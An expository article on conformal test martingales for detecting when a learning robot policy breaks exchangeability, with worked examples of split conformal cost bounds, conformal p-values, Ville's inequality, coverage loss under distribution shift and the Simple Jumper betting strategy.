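# Conformal test martingales for detecting when a learning policy breaks exchangeability

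## Cost bounds for single episodes and the idea of testing by betting

A conformal test martingale is a statistical procedure for monitoring data that arrive one item at a time. It produces a running number that tends to stay small while the data keep their old pattern and can grow very large once the pattern breaks. The procedure comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past observations to compute error bounds without assuming any particular shape for the data's distribution. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the field to papers that Gammerman, Vovk and several co-authors published in 1998 and 1999, and the first sequential conformal tests to 2003.

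One possible use of conformal test martingales is in safety. Suppose engineers have computed an upper limit on how badly a robot's next run can go, and the robot then continues to learn. The limit is based on the old behaviour, so somebody needs to notice when it stops applying. So far researchers have tried these martingales mainly on other kinds of data. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2020) runs them on scanned handwritten digits and on records of staff absences at a Brazilian courier company. The mathematics also applies to safety costs, because it needs only a number for each observation, but that doesn't show how well the tests would perform on them.

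### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one complete run of the policy. For example, a robot might deliver parcels along city pavements, with each delivery being one episode. The operator wants the robot to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians, so a sensor counts the seconds the robot spends closer than that. The total for each delivery is the episode cost, and higher is worse.

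Before the next delivery leaves the depot, the operator wants to know how high its cost might be. A cost bound is a number that the next episode's cost will exceed with probability at most β, the miscoverage level, which the operator chooses. With β = 0.1, the cost stays at or below the bound with probability at least 90%. The average of past costs gives no such guarantee, since costs that average six seconds can include an occasional delivery of sixty. The operator computes the bound from n calibration episodes, which are run under a known policy and not used to train it.

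### Exchangeability

The bound assumes that the costs of the calibration episodes and the next episode are exchangeable. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in any order. Shuffling the deliveries, for example, does not change the probability of any pattern of costs. This assumption is weaker than the usual one that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every episode comes from the same distribution and the outcome of one carries no information about another.

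All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two quantities, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the two quantities leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable. They are not independent, because independence would give every pair probability 1/4.

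Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot's whole trial, including calibration and the next delivery, takes place in a quiet district or a busy one. A high cost on the first delivery then makes it more likely that the district is busy and that the second delivery will also have a high cost. The costs are dependent, but reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the bound still holds. More generally, any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. De Finetti proved a converse, later extended by others, that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

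Exchangeability requires the joint distribution of the episodes to stay the same under any reordering, which is a stronger condition than each episode having the same distribution. Suppose rain comes in spells and wet pavements push pedestrians into the robot's path. Consecutive deliveries will then tend to have more similar costs than deliveries a month apart. Each delivery may still have the same distribution on its own, but moving the second one to fiftieth place would change the joint distribution. Learning can break exchangeability in a more obvious way, since the next episode may come from a different policy than the calibration episodes did.

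### A bound from ranks

The recipe for the bound, known as split conformal prediction, is short. Sort the n calibration costs from lowest to highest, compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest cost as the bound.

Say the operator has run n = 19 calibration deliveries, with these costs in seconds:

1.2, 1.9, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.9, 6.4, 7.0, 7.7, 8.5, 9.6, 11.2, 14.8

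With β = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest cost, 11.2 seconds, is the bound for the next delivery.

The bound works because we can add the next delivery's cost, still unknown, to the list and reason about its place when all 20 costs are sorted. We assume for now that no two are equal. Under exchangeability every ordering of the costs is equally likely, so the new cost is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places. It exceeds the 18th smallest calibration cost only if it is in 19th or 20th place, which has probability 2/20, exactly β. In general the coverage, meaning the probability that the new cost stays within the bound, is k/(n + 1), and the rounding ensures that this is at least 1 − β. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the cost distribution, so it holds even with a few catastrophic deliveries in the tail.

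Ties can only increase coverage. If many deliveries have a cost of exactly zero, the new cost may equal the bound, and a cost equal to the bound counts as covered. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − β by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method is only slightly conservative.

The n + 1 in the formula matters when there are few calibration episodes. An operator with 20 calibration deliveries might take the 90th percentile of the list, its 18th smallest cost. The same rank argument gives that choice a coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The conformal recipe picks the 19th smallest and gets 19/21, about 90.5%. For n = 8 and β = 0.1, k is 9, but the list has only eight costs, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at this level requires at least nine calibration episodes, and with exactly nine it is the largest of their costs.

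The word "split" refers to keeping training data and calibration data apart. A robot will probably do better on routes it has practised than on new ones, so calibrating on costs from those practice runs would make the bound too low.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% covers chance both in which calibration episodes the operator collected and in how the next delivery turns out. If a great many operators each ran 19 calibration deliveries, computed a bound and sent out one more robot, at least nine in ten of them would see a cost within their bound. An operator who collected 19 unusually easy deliveries has a bound that is too low, and later deliveries may exceed it much more often than one time in ten. The guarantee still holds in that case because it applies only to the average over all operators.

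It also concerns one new episode. Counting the equally likely orderings, again without ties, shows what happens over several. In the example with n = 19 and k = 18, the probability that the next m deliveries all stay within the same bound is

(19 × 18) / ((19 + m)(18 + m)).

This probability is 90% for m = 1, 81.4% for two deliveries, and 42% for ten. The figure for two is slightly more than 0.9 × 0.9 because both deliveries are compared with the same bound, so they tend to stay within it or exceed it together.

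The guarantee also does not hold separately for every kind of episode, a limitation that Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss at length. If one delivery in five falls on a market day, the robot could exceed its bound on 30% of market-day deliveries and 5% of all others. The overall rate would still be 10%, which may not satisfy people who walk through the market.

### The conformal p-value

So far the calculation has run forwards, from old costs to a limit on a new one. Once the delivery is over and its cost is known, the same ranks can serve to judge how unusual it was. The conformal p-value is the share of costs, the new one included, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. In the form that Vovk uses,

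p = (number of costs above the new one + θ × number of costs equal to it) / (n + 1),

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new cost always equals itself, so the second count is at least one. A small p-value means an unusually costly episode.

Suppose the twentieth delivery has a cost of 9.0 seconds. Three calibration costs are higher (9.6, 11.2 and 14.8), and only the new cost equals 9.0, so the p-value is (3 + θ)/20. If the random number θ is 0.4, p = 0.17. If the new cost were 12.0 seconds instead, only one calibration cost would be higher, and the p-value would be (1 + θ)/20, which is between 0.05 and 0.10.

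These results match the bound. The 12-second delivery broke the limit of 11.2 seconds, and its p-value cannot be above β = 0.1. The 9-second delivery stayed within the limit, and its p-value cannot be below 0.15. The match is exact for the version of the p-value without randomness, which sets θ to 1. A new cost exceeds the k-th smallest calibration cost if and only if at most n − k calibration costs are at or above it, which is equivalent to p ≤ β. The cost bound and the p-value therefore both come from ranking the costs, and the bound is the highest cost whose p-value would still be above β.

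Without the random number θ, and with no ties, the p-value in the example could take only the 20 values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The random number spreads each value evenly over the interval below it, so under exchangeability the p-value is uniformly distributed, meaning that every stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 has a probability equal to its length. This also holds with ties. If six calibration deliveries and the new one all have a cost of zero seconds, and the other 13 have higher costs, the p-value is (13 + 7θ)/20, which spreads the tied episodes over the top 35% of the interval.

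### Betting against the null hypothesis

One exceedance is weak evidence that the robot has changed, because one delivery in ten may exceed its bound when nothing has gone wrong. By the count above, an operator who sounded the alarm at the first exceedance would have a 58% chance of doing so within ten deliveries, even if every delivery were exchangeable with the calibration runs. The operator needs a way to add up evidence from many episodes and check the total after each one, without the repeated checks themselves producing false alarms.

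In testing by betting, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, here that the episodes are exchangeable. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) uses a protocol from the statistician Glenn Shafer, in which she places a bet, observes the outcome, collects the payoff and decides whether to continue. The bets must be fair under the null hypothesis, so that no strategy earns a profit in expectation. Her current wealth measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, because if it becomes large, either she has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

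Suppose a gambler bets on the robot's next p-value, p. Her wealth is multiplied by 4 if p is at most 0.1 and by 2/3 otherwise. Under exchangeability, p is at most 0.1 with probability 0.1, so the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, and the bet is fair. If she starts with 1 and the next four deliveries bring a small p-value, an ordinary one and then two more small ones, her wealth goes to 4, then 2.67, then 10.67 and finally 42.67.

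The payoffs 4 and 2/3 in the bet above are likelihood ratios: the probability of the outcome under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) notes that this is the obvious payoff when both hypotheses are fully specified. Here the alternative is that small p-values turn up 40% of the time, compared with 10% under the null, so the payoff is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a small p-value and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 otherwise. Betting functions generalise this to payoffs that vary with the exact p-value.

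Each bet must be fair given everything the gambler has already seen. If successive p-values carried information about each other, she could use it to profit without any change in the robot. Vovk states that the randomised p-values are independent of one another as well as uniform when each new observation joins the list with which later ones are compared, so she has no such information to exploit.

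This kind of wealth process is a test martingale, meaning that it starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected next value equal to its current value whenever the null hypothesis is true. Many results require only that the expected next value is no higher than the current one, and such a process is called a test supermartingale. In the robot example, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 20% per delivery over a long run of exchangeable deliveries, but rare lucky streaks keep its expected value at 1. If small p-values become three times as common, at 30% of deliveries, her wealth typically grows by about 14% per delivery.

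### Ville's inequality

How large must the wealth be before it justifies an alarm? The answer goes back to Jean Ville, who in 1939 formulated the idea of a test martingale and proved the inequality that now bears his name. For any test martingale and any α between 0 and 1, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An operator who will accept a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can set α = 0.05 and wait until wealth reaches 20. The gambler in the example passed 20 at the fourth delivery. The level α limits the chance of a false alarm at any time, however long the monitor runs, whereas β limits the chance that a single delivery exceeds its bound.

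To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α. Every bet is fair and her decision to stop uses only past outcomes, so her expected wealth after any fixed number t of episodes is still 1. (This is a simple case of the optional stopping theorem, which *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) applies to the same kind of game.) She holds at least 1/α if she has stopped by then and at least zero otherwise, so her expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability that she has stopped. Since her expected wealth is 1, that probability is at most α. This is true for every t, and letting t grow without limit shows that the probability that she ever stops is also at most α.

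Markov's inequality, a more familiar result, gives the same limit α on the chance of a false alarm at one time fixed in advance, as *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) points out. Ville's inequality extends this to all times together without raising the limit, so the operator may check the total after every delivery. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice and attributes the gap to overshoot. Wealth moves in jumps and usually lands somewhat above the threshold, as it did when the gambler went from 10.67 to 42.67, past the threshold of 20. With bets as coarse as hers, the true chance of a false alarm can be well below α.

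The proof also shows why the gambler may never stake more than she has. If she could borrow without limit, she could double her stake after every loss until a win recovered all her losses, and so reach any target almost surely, even in a fair game.

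## When a learning policy breaks exchangeability, and when it does not

Learning gives the gambler an expected profit only if it changes the pattern of the robot's costs. A new policy may leave that pattern unchanged. For example, the robot may find a shorter way across the park but still spend the same number of seconds too close to pedestrians. Costs can also change while the policy stays the same.

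### The deployment stream

The robot runs the first n episodes, the calibration episodes, under a fixed policy π₀. After that, a learning algorithm A chooses the policy for each episode from the record of all earlier ones. For every episode t after the n-th,

π_t = A(episodes 1, …, t − 1), and C_t has the distribution F(π_t),

where C_t is the cost of episode t and F(π) is the distribution of costs that policy π produces in the current environment. The calibration costs all have the distribution F(π₀) and are independent of one another. Earlier episodes affect the next cost only through the policy.

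F depends on the people around the robot as well as on the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) studies this dependence with a car and a pedestrian. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates, so records of the car driving slowly are not exchangeable with runs in which it speeds up.

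If F(π_t) equals F(π₀) for every policy the algorithm might choose, each new cost has the same distribution whatever came before it, so the costs are i.i.d. and therefore exchangeable. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose two calibration deliveries each cost 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, and a robot makes the third delivery cost 1 if exactly one of the first two did, and 0 otherwise. The possible results are (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), all equally likely. Reordering the costs in any of the last three results gives one of the same three, so the costs are exchangeable even though the first two determine the third. No ordinary learner would behave like this, and in practice exchangeability depends on whether F(π_t) has moved away from F(π₀).

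### Which changes matter

With a frozen policy in a stable environment, nothing moves, and the cost bound applies to the next delivery as before.

**Updates that do not change costs.** A robot might learn to save battery on hills. Anyone with its full movement records could tell the March deliveries from the January ones, but the costs would look the same and remain exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the more general point that detailed data can change a great deal while a single score computed from them keeps a similar distribution.

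Something close to this happened in a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in which one drone flew among five others. They compared four rules for setting the drone's safety margin, and no test flight had a collision under any of them, including a rule that updated the policy without allowing for the effect of the update. They think this is because the other drones had trained among neighbours that all avoided collisions, so the updates changed those drones' behaviour very little. The evidence is limited because each round had only 100 test flights, and zero collisions in that many flights is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

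An operator may calibrate on deliveries from an old policy, then switch once to a new policy and keep it fixed. The new deliveries are exchangeable with one another but not with the calibration deliveries, so only a comparison between the two groups can reveal the switch.

Sometimes the bound itself causes the switch. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller must keep a quantity x at or above zero. The controller's model predicts that an input u changes x at rate u, but x actually changes at rate −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. The calibration policy always applies the same negative input, which raises x, so every calibration run is safe. Engineers measure the model's error on these runs and give the resulting bound to the controller as a safety margin. When x is near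 zero, the controller now applies a large positive input to raise it, and x falls below zero instead. The bound is valid for the calibration policy but not for the controller that uses it.

If the robot learns after every delivery, its policy may drift gradually, changing only a little with each update. An increase in average cost of 0.01 standard deviations per delivery would be too small to notice from one day to the next, but after 50 deliveries it would add up to half a standard deviation. Slow drift is also harder to detect quickly because there is no single moment of change to find.

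Learning should lower costs. If it makes every cost level less likely to be exceeded, exchangeability fails, but the bound still holds and is conservative. A test martingale that bets on any departure from uniform p-values would eventually raise an alarm, while one that bets only on small p-values would lose value.

The bound can become invalid even if the average falls. A robot that learns to drive faster might spend less time near people on most deliveries but get stuck in a crowd on 15% of them. Its average time near people could fall while the coverage of a 90% bound dropped to 85%.

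**Caution after an exceedance.** Suppose a delivery exceeds the bound with probability 10% under the usual policy, and after each exceedance the robot drives the next delivery so slowly that it cannot exceed the bound. In the long run, about 9.1% of deliveries (1 in 11) exceed it, so coverage is slightly better than the operator asked for. But two exceedances never occur in a row, while two exceedances with one delivery between them occur about 0.9% of the time. Under exchangeability, these patterns would be equally likely. A gambler who noticed this could wait for an exceedance and then stake everything on the next delivery staying within the bound. She would win every such bet, at the fair payoff of 1/0.9.

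Dependence can also raise the exceedance rate. If the robot instead hurried to make up for lost time, and 30% of the deliveries after an exceedance also exceeded the bound, the long-run rate would be 12.5%.

**A new environment.** If a café puts tables on the pavement while the policy stays frozen, costs rise just as they might after a bad update. We cannot tell from the costs alone which of the two happened.

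### How much coverage a shift can cost

When costs are normally distributed, the damage is easy to calculate. The table assumes enough calibration episodes for the bound to be at the 90th percentile of the old costs, and it assumes that the new costs have the same spread but a higher mean.

| Upward shift, in standard deviations | Actual coverage | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
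| 0.25 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 61% | 52% |
| 2 | 24% | 22% |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the exceedance rate from 10% to 22%. A downward shift of the same size would raise coverage to 96%.

The last column comes from a general result that doesn't need normal costs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that

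coverage ≥ 1 − β − (total variation distance between the old and new distributions).

For any fixed set of calibration episodes, "the next cost stays within the bound" is a single event, so its probability can change by at most the total variation distance. The same limit holds after averaging over calibration sets.

Coverage can fall by as much as the inequality allows. If a new policy moves one delivery in five from below the bound to above it and doesn't change the others, the distance is 0.2 and coverage falls from 90% to 70%. The distance is the same for an improvement of half a standard deviation as for a deterioration of that size, so the guaranteed minimum is 70% in both cases.

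Only the distance between the cost distributions matters here. It never exceeds the distance between the distributions of complete episodes, because the cost is calculated from the episode.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains the same inequality and a version for a particular calibration set, which holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of that set. This version lowers the coverage guarantee by a further √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05, this is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 calibration episodes. For the 19 deliveries in the running example it is about 31 points, which reduces a 90% guarantee to about 59% even before any shift.

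Gradual drift needs a more general result, because every episode may have a different distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give one that holds for data with any joint distribution. Each calibration episode has a weight, fixed in advance, and a distance, which is how much the joint distribution changes when that episode swaps places with the new one. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted sum of these distances. If drift is slow, giving recent episodes more weight keeps the sum small.

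In the car and pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, coverage fell to almost zero, against a target of 90%, when the bounds were never recalculated. The bounds limited how far the pedestrian could stray from a predicted path, and the prediction deliberately left out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. They allowed a deviation of about 0.54, while a bound corrected for the policy's influence settled near 0.78. The pedestrian's random movements were small, which is probably why nearly every run exceeded a bound that was only moderately too low. The simulation was designed to have a strong reaction and the bound was on prediction error, so we can't infer from it how far the coverage of a safety cost would fall with real pedestrians.

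### An objection: the policy has obviously changed

If the operator knows that the robot is learning, why test for change at all? The objection goes like this:

1. The operator's records show that the current policy differs from the calibration policy.
2. Different policies produce episodes with different distributions.
3. Exchangeable episodes all have the same distribution.
4. The null hypothesis is therefore false, and the operator knows this before the first monitored delivery.
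5. Testing a hypothesis that one knows to be false is pointless. An alarm adds nothing to the records, and the absence of an alarm shows only that there were too few data.

The second premise is usually true of complete episodes, but the test concerns their costs. Two policies can produce different movements but the same distribution of costs, as with the battery-saving robot, so the fourth step doesn't follow. The update log can't show whether the costs have changed, and it doesn't record the café's new tables.

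The fifth premise is also too strong. An operator may be quite sure that the latest update changed costs a little, but not know in which direction or by how much. If the gambler grows rich by betting on small p-values, the operator learns that high costs have become more common, which the records didn't show.

This reply is limited because the null hypothesis is still exact equality. A monitor that runs long enough may raise an alarm over an increase of 0.01 standard deviations, which lowers coverage from 90% to 89.8%. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is lower and easier to predict, a standard conformal test martingale can still raise an alarm, although nobody needs to act. Separating harmful changes from harmless ones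 requires a different null hypothesis or more selective bets. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove equality either, since the costs may have changed by too little to detect with the data so far.

### Correcting the bound for a known change

If the operator knows how the policy has changed, she may be able to correct the bound instead of waiting for an alarm.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formalises the simplest version of the problem, in which a learner uses its data to choose what to try next. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the relationship between inputs and outcomes. For the robot, the input could be its route, and the outcome the cost on that route.

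Suppose the old policy took the market street or the riverside path with equal probability, and a new policy, trained on other data, takes the market street 90% of the time. Market deliveries are now 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common as during calibration, and riverside deliveries are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common. The operator can weight the old costs by these ratios. If the nine lowest of the 19 calibration costs came from the riverside and the ten highest from the market, the weights add up to 19.8. The next delivery, if it goes through the market, adds 1.8, for a total of 21.6. The bound is the lowest cost at which the running total of calibration weights reaches 90% of 21.6, which is 19.44. The running total is 18 at the 18th cost and 19.8 at the 19th, so the bound rises from 11.2 seconds to 14.8.

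Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend this method to learners that update many times, each time using all their past data. More generally, they treat the calibration data and the new observation as an unordered collection and weight each value by the probability that it came last. They prove that a bound computed with these weights has the promised coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. Exchangeability is the special case in which all the weights are equal. In principle, then, a bound can be valid without exchangeability if we know how likely each ordering was.

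That knowledge is hard to get. The general calculation uses the full joint density and goes through every ordering, which for 20 deliveries means about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The problem is easier when the learner chooses its own inputs, because the unknown relationship between inputs and outcomes cancels out. This leaves only the probabilities with which the learner chose each input, which its designers can look up. The computation still grows quickly with the number of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights from the most recent few updates. In their experiments on protein design and on choosing training data, the weighted conformal bounds kept their coverage when ordinary ones lost it. However, some of the weighted intervals for the protein designs were infinitely wide because the learner had moved too far from its calibration data.

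These weights would be wrong if pedestrians grew used to the robot and began to walk closer to it, because the same route would then have a different cost distribution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle such reactions by adding a margin to the bound. They assume that the change in a pedestrian's path is at most a known constant times the change in policy. Before each update, they multiply this constant by the size of the planned policy change and add the result to the latest bound. In the car and pedestrian simulation, this kept coverage at its target. When the bound was recalculated after each round without the margin, coverage fell close to zero in the early rounds because each bound described the previous policy. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar correction for groups of agents, whose behaviour changes whenever their safety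 margins do. The guarantee depends on the constant, which someone would have to estimate for real pedestrians.

If the data depend strongly enough on the deployed predictor, there may be no correction that works. Mahrous and Di Pietro study predictors whose deployment changes the data, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. They assume that the total variation distance between the data distributions produced by any two predictors is at most L times the distance between the predictors, and they seek coverage at the point where repeated retraining settles down. For L below 1, such coverage is possible, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. For L of 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and a useful prediction in every such environment.

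The proof compares two environments in which the outcome is either 0 or 1. In one, the probability of a 1 is always slightly higher than the predictor's forecast, and in the other it is always slightly lower. Retraining drives the forecast towards 1 in the first environment and towards 0 in the second, but at any given forecast the data look almost the same. A limited sample isn't enough to tell the two apart, so a safe prediction has to include both outcomes. This is a worst-case result about predictors, and a useful bound might still be possible for a particular robot with a large L.

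Another option is to drop the guarantee for each episode. *CAS* (2026), a method for AI search agents, treats a continually evolving policy as a violation of the i.i.d. assumption and uses adaptive conformal inference, which loosens the bound after each miss and tightens it after each success. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches the target however the data change. But a monitor could also reach 90% coverage by issuing an infinite bound nine times out of ten and an impossibly low one the tenth time, so we can infer little about the next delivery from the long-run share.

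The operator may also want to use the bounds to decide which policy to deploy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that this invalidates the bounds. If she estimates the risk of each candidate and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe, she will tend to pick a candidate whose risk the calibration data happen to understate. Their alternative limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a trusted one, and uses the trusted policy's data to set the limit. In their test on a small language model that proposed sequences and learned from the results, the share of proposals that broke the constraints quickly rose above 80% without the limit.

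The method uses the learner's action probabilities, which are known, to account for the part of the shift that the learner causes. It assumes that the distribution of situations the learner encounters stays the same. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring with conformal martingales to detect when that distribution changes.

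## Building a test martingale from conformal p-values

To build a test martingale, the operator ranks each delivery among all deliveries so far, with the calibration deliveries listed first. The p-value of the i-th delivery, p_i, comes from applying the earlier formula to the first i costs, so the divisor is i. Each delivery has its own random number θ_i.

### Why the p-values are independent and uniform

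If the first N episodes are exchangeable, the p-values p_1, …, p_N are independent and uniformly distributed on [0,1]. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, state this theorem for any finite N, so it covers a trial with a fixed number of deliveries, where exchangeable costs need not be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

If three deliveries have different costs (low, medium and high), the six possible orders are equally likely under exchangeability. For each order, the table gives the second delivery's rank among the first two and the third delivery's rank among all three, where rank 1 is the highest cost.

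| Order of costs | Place of the second | Place of the third |
|---|---|---|
| low, medium, high | 1 | 1 |
| low, high, medium | 1 | 2 |
| medium, high, low | 1 | 3 |
| medium, low, high | 2 | 1 |
| high, low, medium | 2 | 2 |
| high, medium, low | 2 | 3 |

Every combination of places appears exactly once, so each has probability 1/6. The third delivery is equally likely to take any of the three places, whatever the place of the second.

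The same argument works for N deliveries. Each of the 1 × 2 × … × N possible orders gives a different combination of places, and there are equally many possible combinations. The places are therefore independent, and the i-th is equally likely to be any number from 1 to i. As before, the random number θ_i then makes the p-value uniform.

Like the cost bound, this result holds for any distribution of costs. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) draws a practical conclusion from this. Once the gambler has chosen her betting rule, her wealth has the same distribution under every exchangeable law. Before the robot makes any deliveries, the operator can therefore simulate how wealth behaves when nothing has changed by running the rule thousands of times on uniform random numbers.

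### Why the gambler has to forget the costs

It might seem simpler to bet on the costs directly. Suppose the gambler records only whether each delivery takes more than 10 seconds near pedestrians. Her wealth will be multiplied by a if the next delivery exceeds 10 seconds and by b if it doesn't. If the true exceedance rate is q, the bet is fair when

qa + (1 − q)b = 1.

Exchangeability allows any rate q, so this equation must hold for every q. The only solution is a = b = 1, which means she cannot bet at all.

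The same problem arises with any kind of data. Vovk (2023), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, explains that the null hypothesis puts no restriction on the distribution of the next observation, so a single martingale that retains all the data and is valid under every exchangeable distribution must stay at 1.

Conformal p-values avoid this problem because their distribution under the null hypothesis is always uniform. A bet on them only has to be fair under that distribution, and many bets are. However, the gambler must choose each bet using only the earlier p-values, not the costs.

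Suppose she cheats by looking at the 19 calibration times and sees that all were below three seconds, although similar robots usually need five to ten. The calibration runs were probably lucky, so the next deliveries will probably rank near the top of the list. She could bet on small p-values and expect a profit even if nothing about the robot had changed.

The decision to stop must also depend only on the p-values. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α meets this condition, because wealth is computed from the p-values alone. But if the operator uses the cost records to choose when to stop, the expected wealth at that moment may exceed 1.

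Vovk points out in *Testing randomness* that forgetting alone may not be enough. If every cost is 0 or 1, the gambler can usually tell which it was from the movements of a martingale without random numbers, and so has forgotten nothing. With random numbers, a cost of 1 can give any p-value from 0 up to the share of 1s so far, and a cost of 0 can give any p-value above that share. A p-value in the middle could therefore have come from either.

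### Linear bets and the Simple Jumper

A betting function f gives the payoff for each possible p-value. It must never be negative, and the area under its curve must be 1. One of the simplest choices is a straight line,

f_ε(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

A uniform p-value averages 0.5, so the expected payoff is 1 for any ε. With ε = −1 the payoff is 1.5 − p, which is higher for smaller p-values, so this is a bet on rising costs. With ε = 1 it is 0.5 + p, a bet on falling costs, and ε = 0 means no bet. These bets are cautious, since even if every p-value were almost zero, the bet with ε = −1 would need eight deliveries to turn 1 into at least 20.

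The gambler usually doesn't know in advance which way costs will move, or when. Vovk, Petej and their co-authors use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which divides her starting wealth equally among three accounts, one each for ε = −1, 0 and 1. At every delivery she does the following:

1. She takes 1% of the money in each account and shares it out equally among the three.
2. She multiplies each account by its own payoff, f_ε(p).
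3. She adds up the accounts to get her current wealth.

If C_ε is the money in account ε and C is the total, she first replaces C_ε with (1 − J)C_ε + (J/3)C, where the jumping rate J is 0.01, and then multiplies the result by f_ε(p). The first step only moves money between accounts and the second uses fair bets, so the total is a test martingale.

Winning accounts grow to make up most of the total, so the gambler gradually shifts her bets towards the direction that has been winning. Redistribution keeps the other accounts from shrinking to almost nothing. Without it, the account for rising costs would typically lose about 4.4% per ordinary delivery and hold about 0.01% of its starting value after 200. With it, the account has at least 1/300 of her total wealth at the start of every bet.

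### Ten deliveries by hand

Suppose the robot makes four ordinary deliveries after the 19 calibration runs, and then an update makes it drive closer to people. The costs and random numbers behind this table are invented.

| Delivery | Cost (seconds) | p-value | Wealth with ε = −1 throughout | Wealth with the Simple Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
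| 22 | 7.3 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 23 | 3.3 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 10.3 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 12.6 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 6.8 | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 27 | 13.9 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| 28 | 16.0 | 0.02 | 2.79 | 1.31 |
| 29 | 11.7 | 0.15 | 3.77 | 1.62 |

Eleven calibration values are above the 4.4 seconds of delivery 20. With θ = 0.4, its p-value is 11.4/20 = 0.57, and the bet with ε = −1 multiplies wealth by 1.5 − 0.57 = 0.93. Under this bet, wealth falls by almost half over the four ordinary deliveries, then grows nearly sevenfold over the six with high values.

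For the Simple Jumper, delivery 20 changes the three accounts from 1/3 each to 0.310, 0.333 and 0.357, which still add up to 1. Redistribution barely changes these amounts. Delivery 21 has a p-value of 0.88, so the payoffs are 0.62, 1 and 1.38. The accounts become 0.192, 0.333 and 0.492, for a total of 1.02.

The Jumper reacted late to the update because three of the first four p-values were above 0.5. By delivery 23, the account betting on falling costs was the largest, and it lost heavily when costs rose. By delivery 29, the account betting on rising costs held 1.26 of the total 1.62.

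Neither strategy has reached 20. If every later p-value were 0.10, the bet with ε = −1 would reach it after five more deliveries and the Jumper after nine. The earlier bet with payoffs of 4 and 2/3 would have passed 20 at delivery 28. It does well here because four of the six costly deliveries have p-values of at most 0.1. If all six had p-values of 0.2, it would lose a third of its money on each one, while the bet with ε = −1 would gain 30%.

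Delivery 29 exceeded the 11.2-second bound, but its p-value is 0.15 because the slow deliveries before it were already in the list and made it look less unusual.

### Learning the bet from past p-values

If the gambler knew the density ρ of the p-values after a change, her best betting function would be ρ. Vovk proves that this choice gives the largest expected increase in log wealth. Log wealth is a natural target because wealth is a product of payoffs, so the logarithms of the payoffs add up over a long run.

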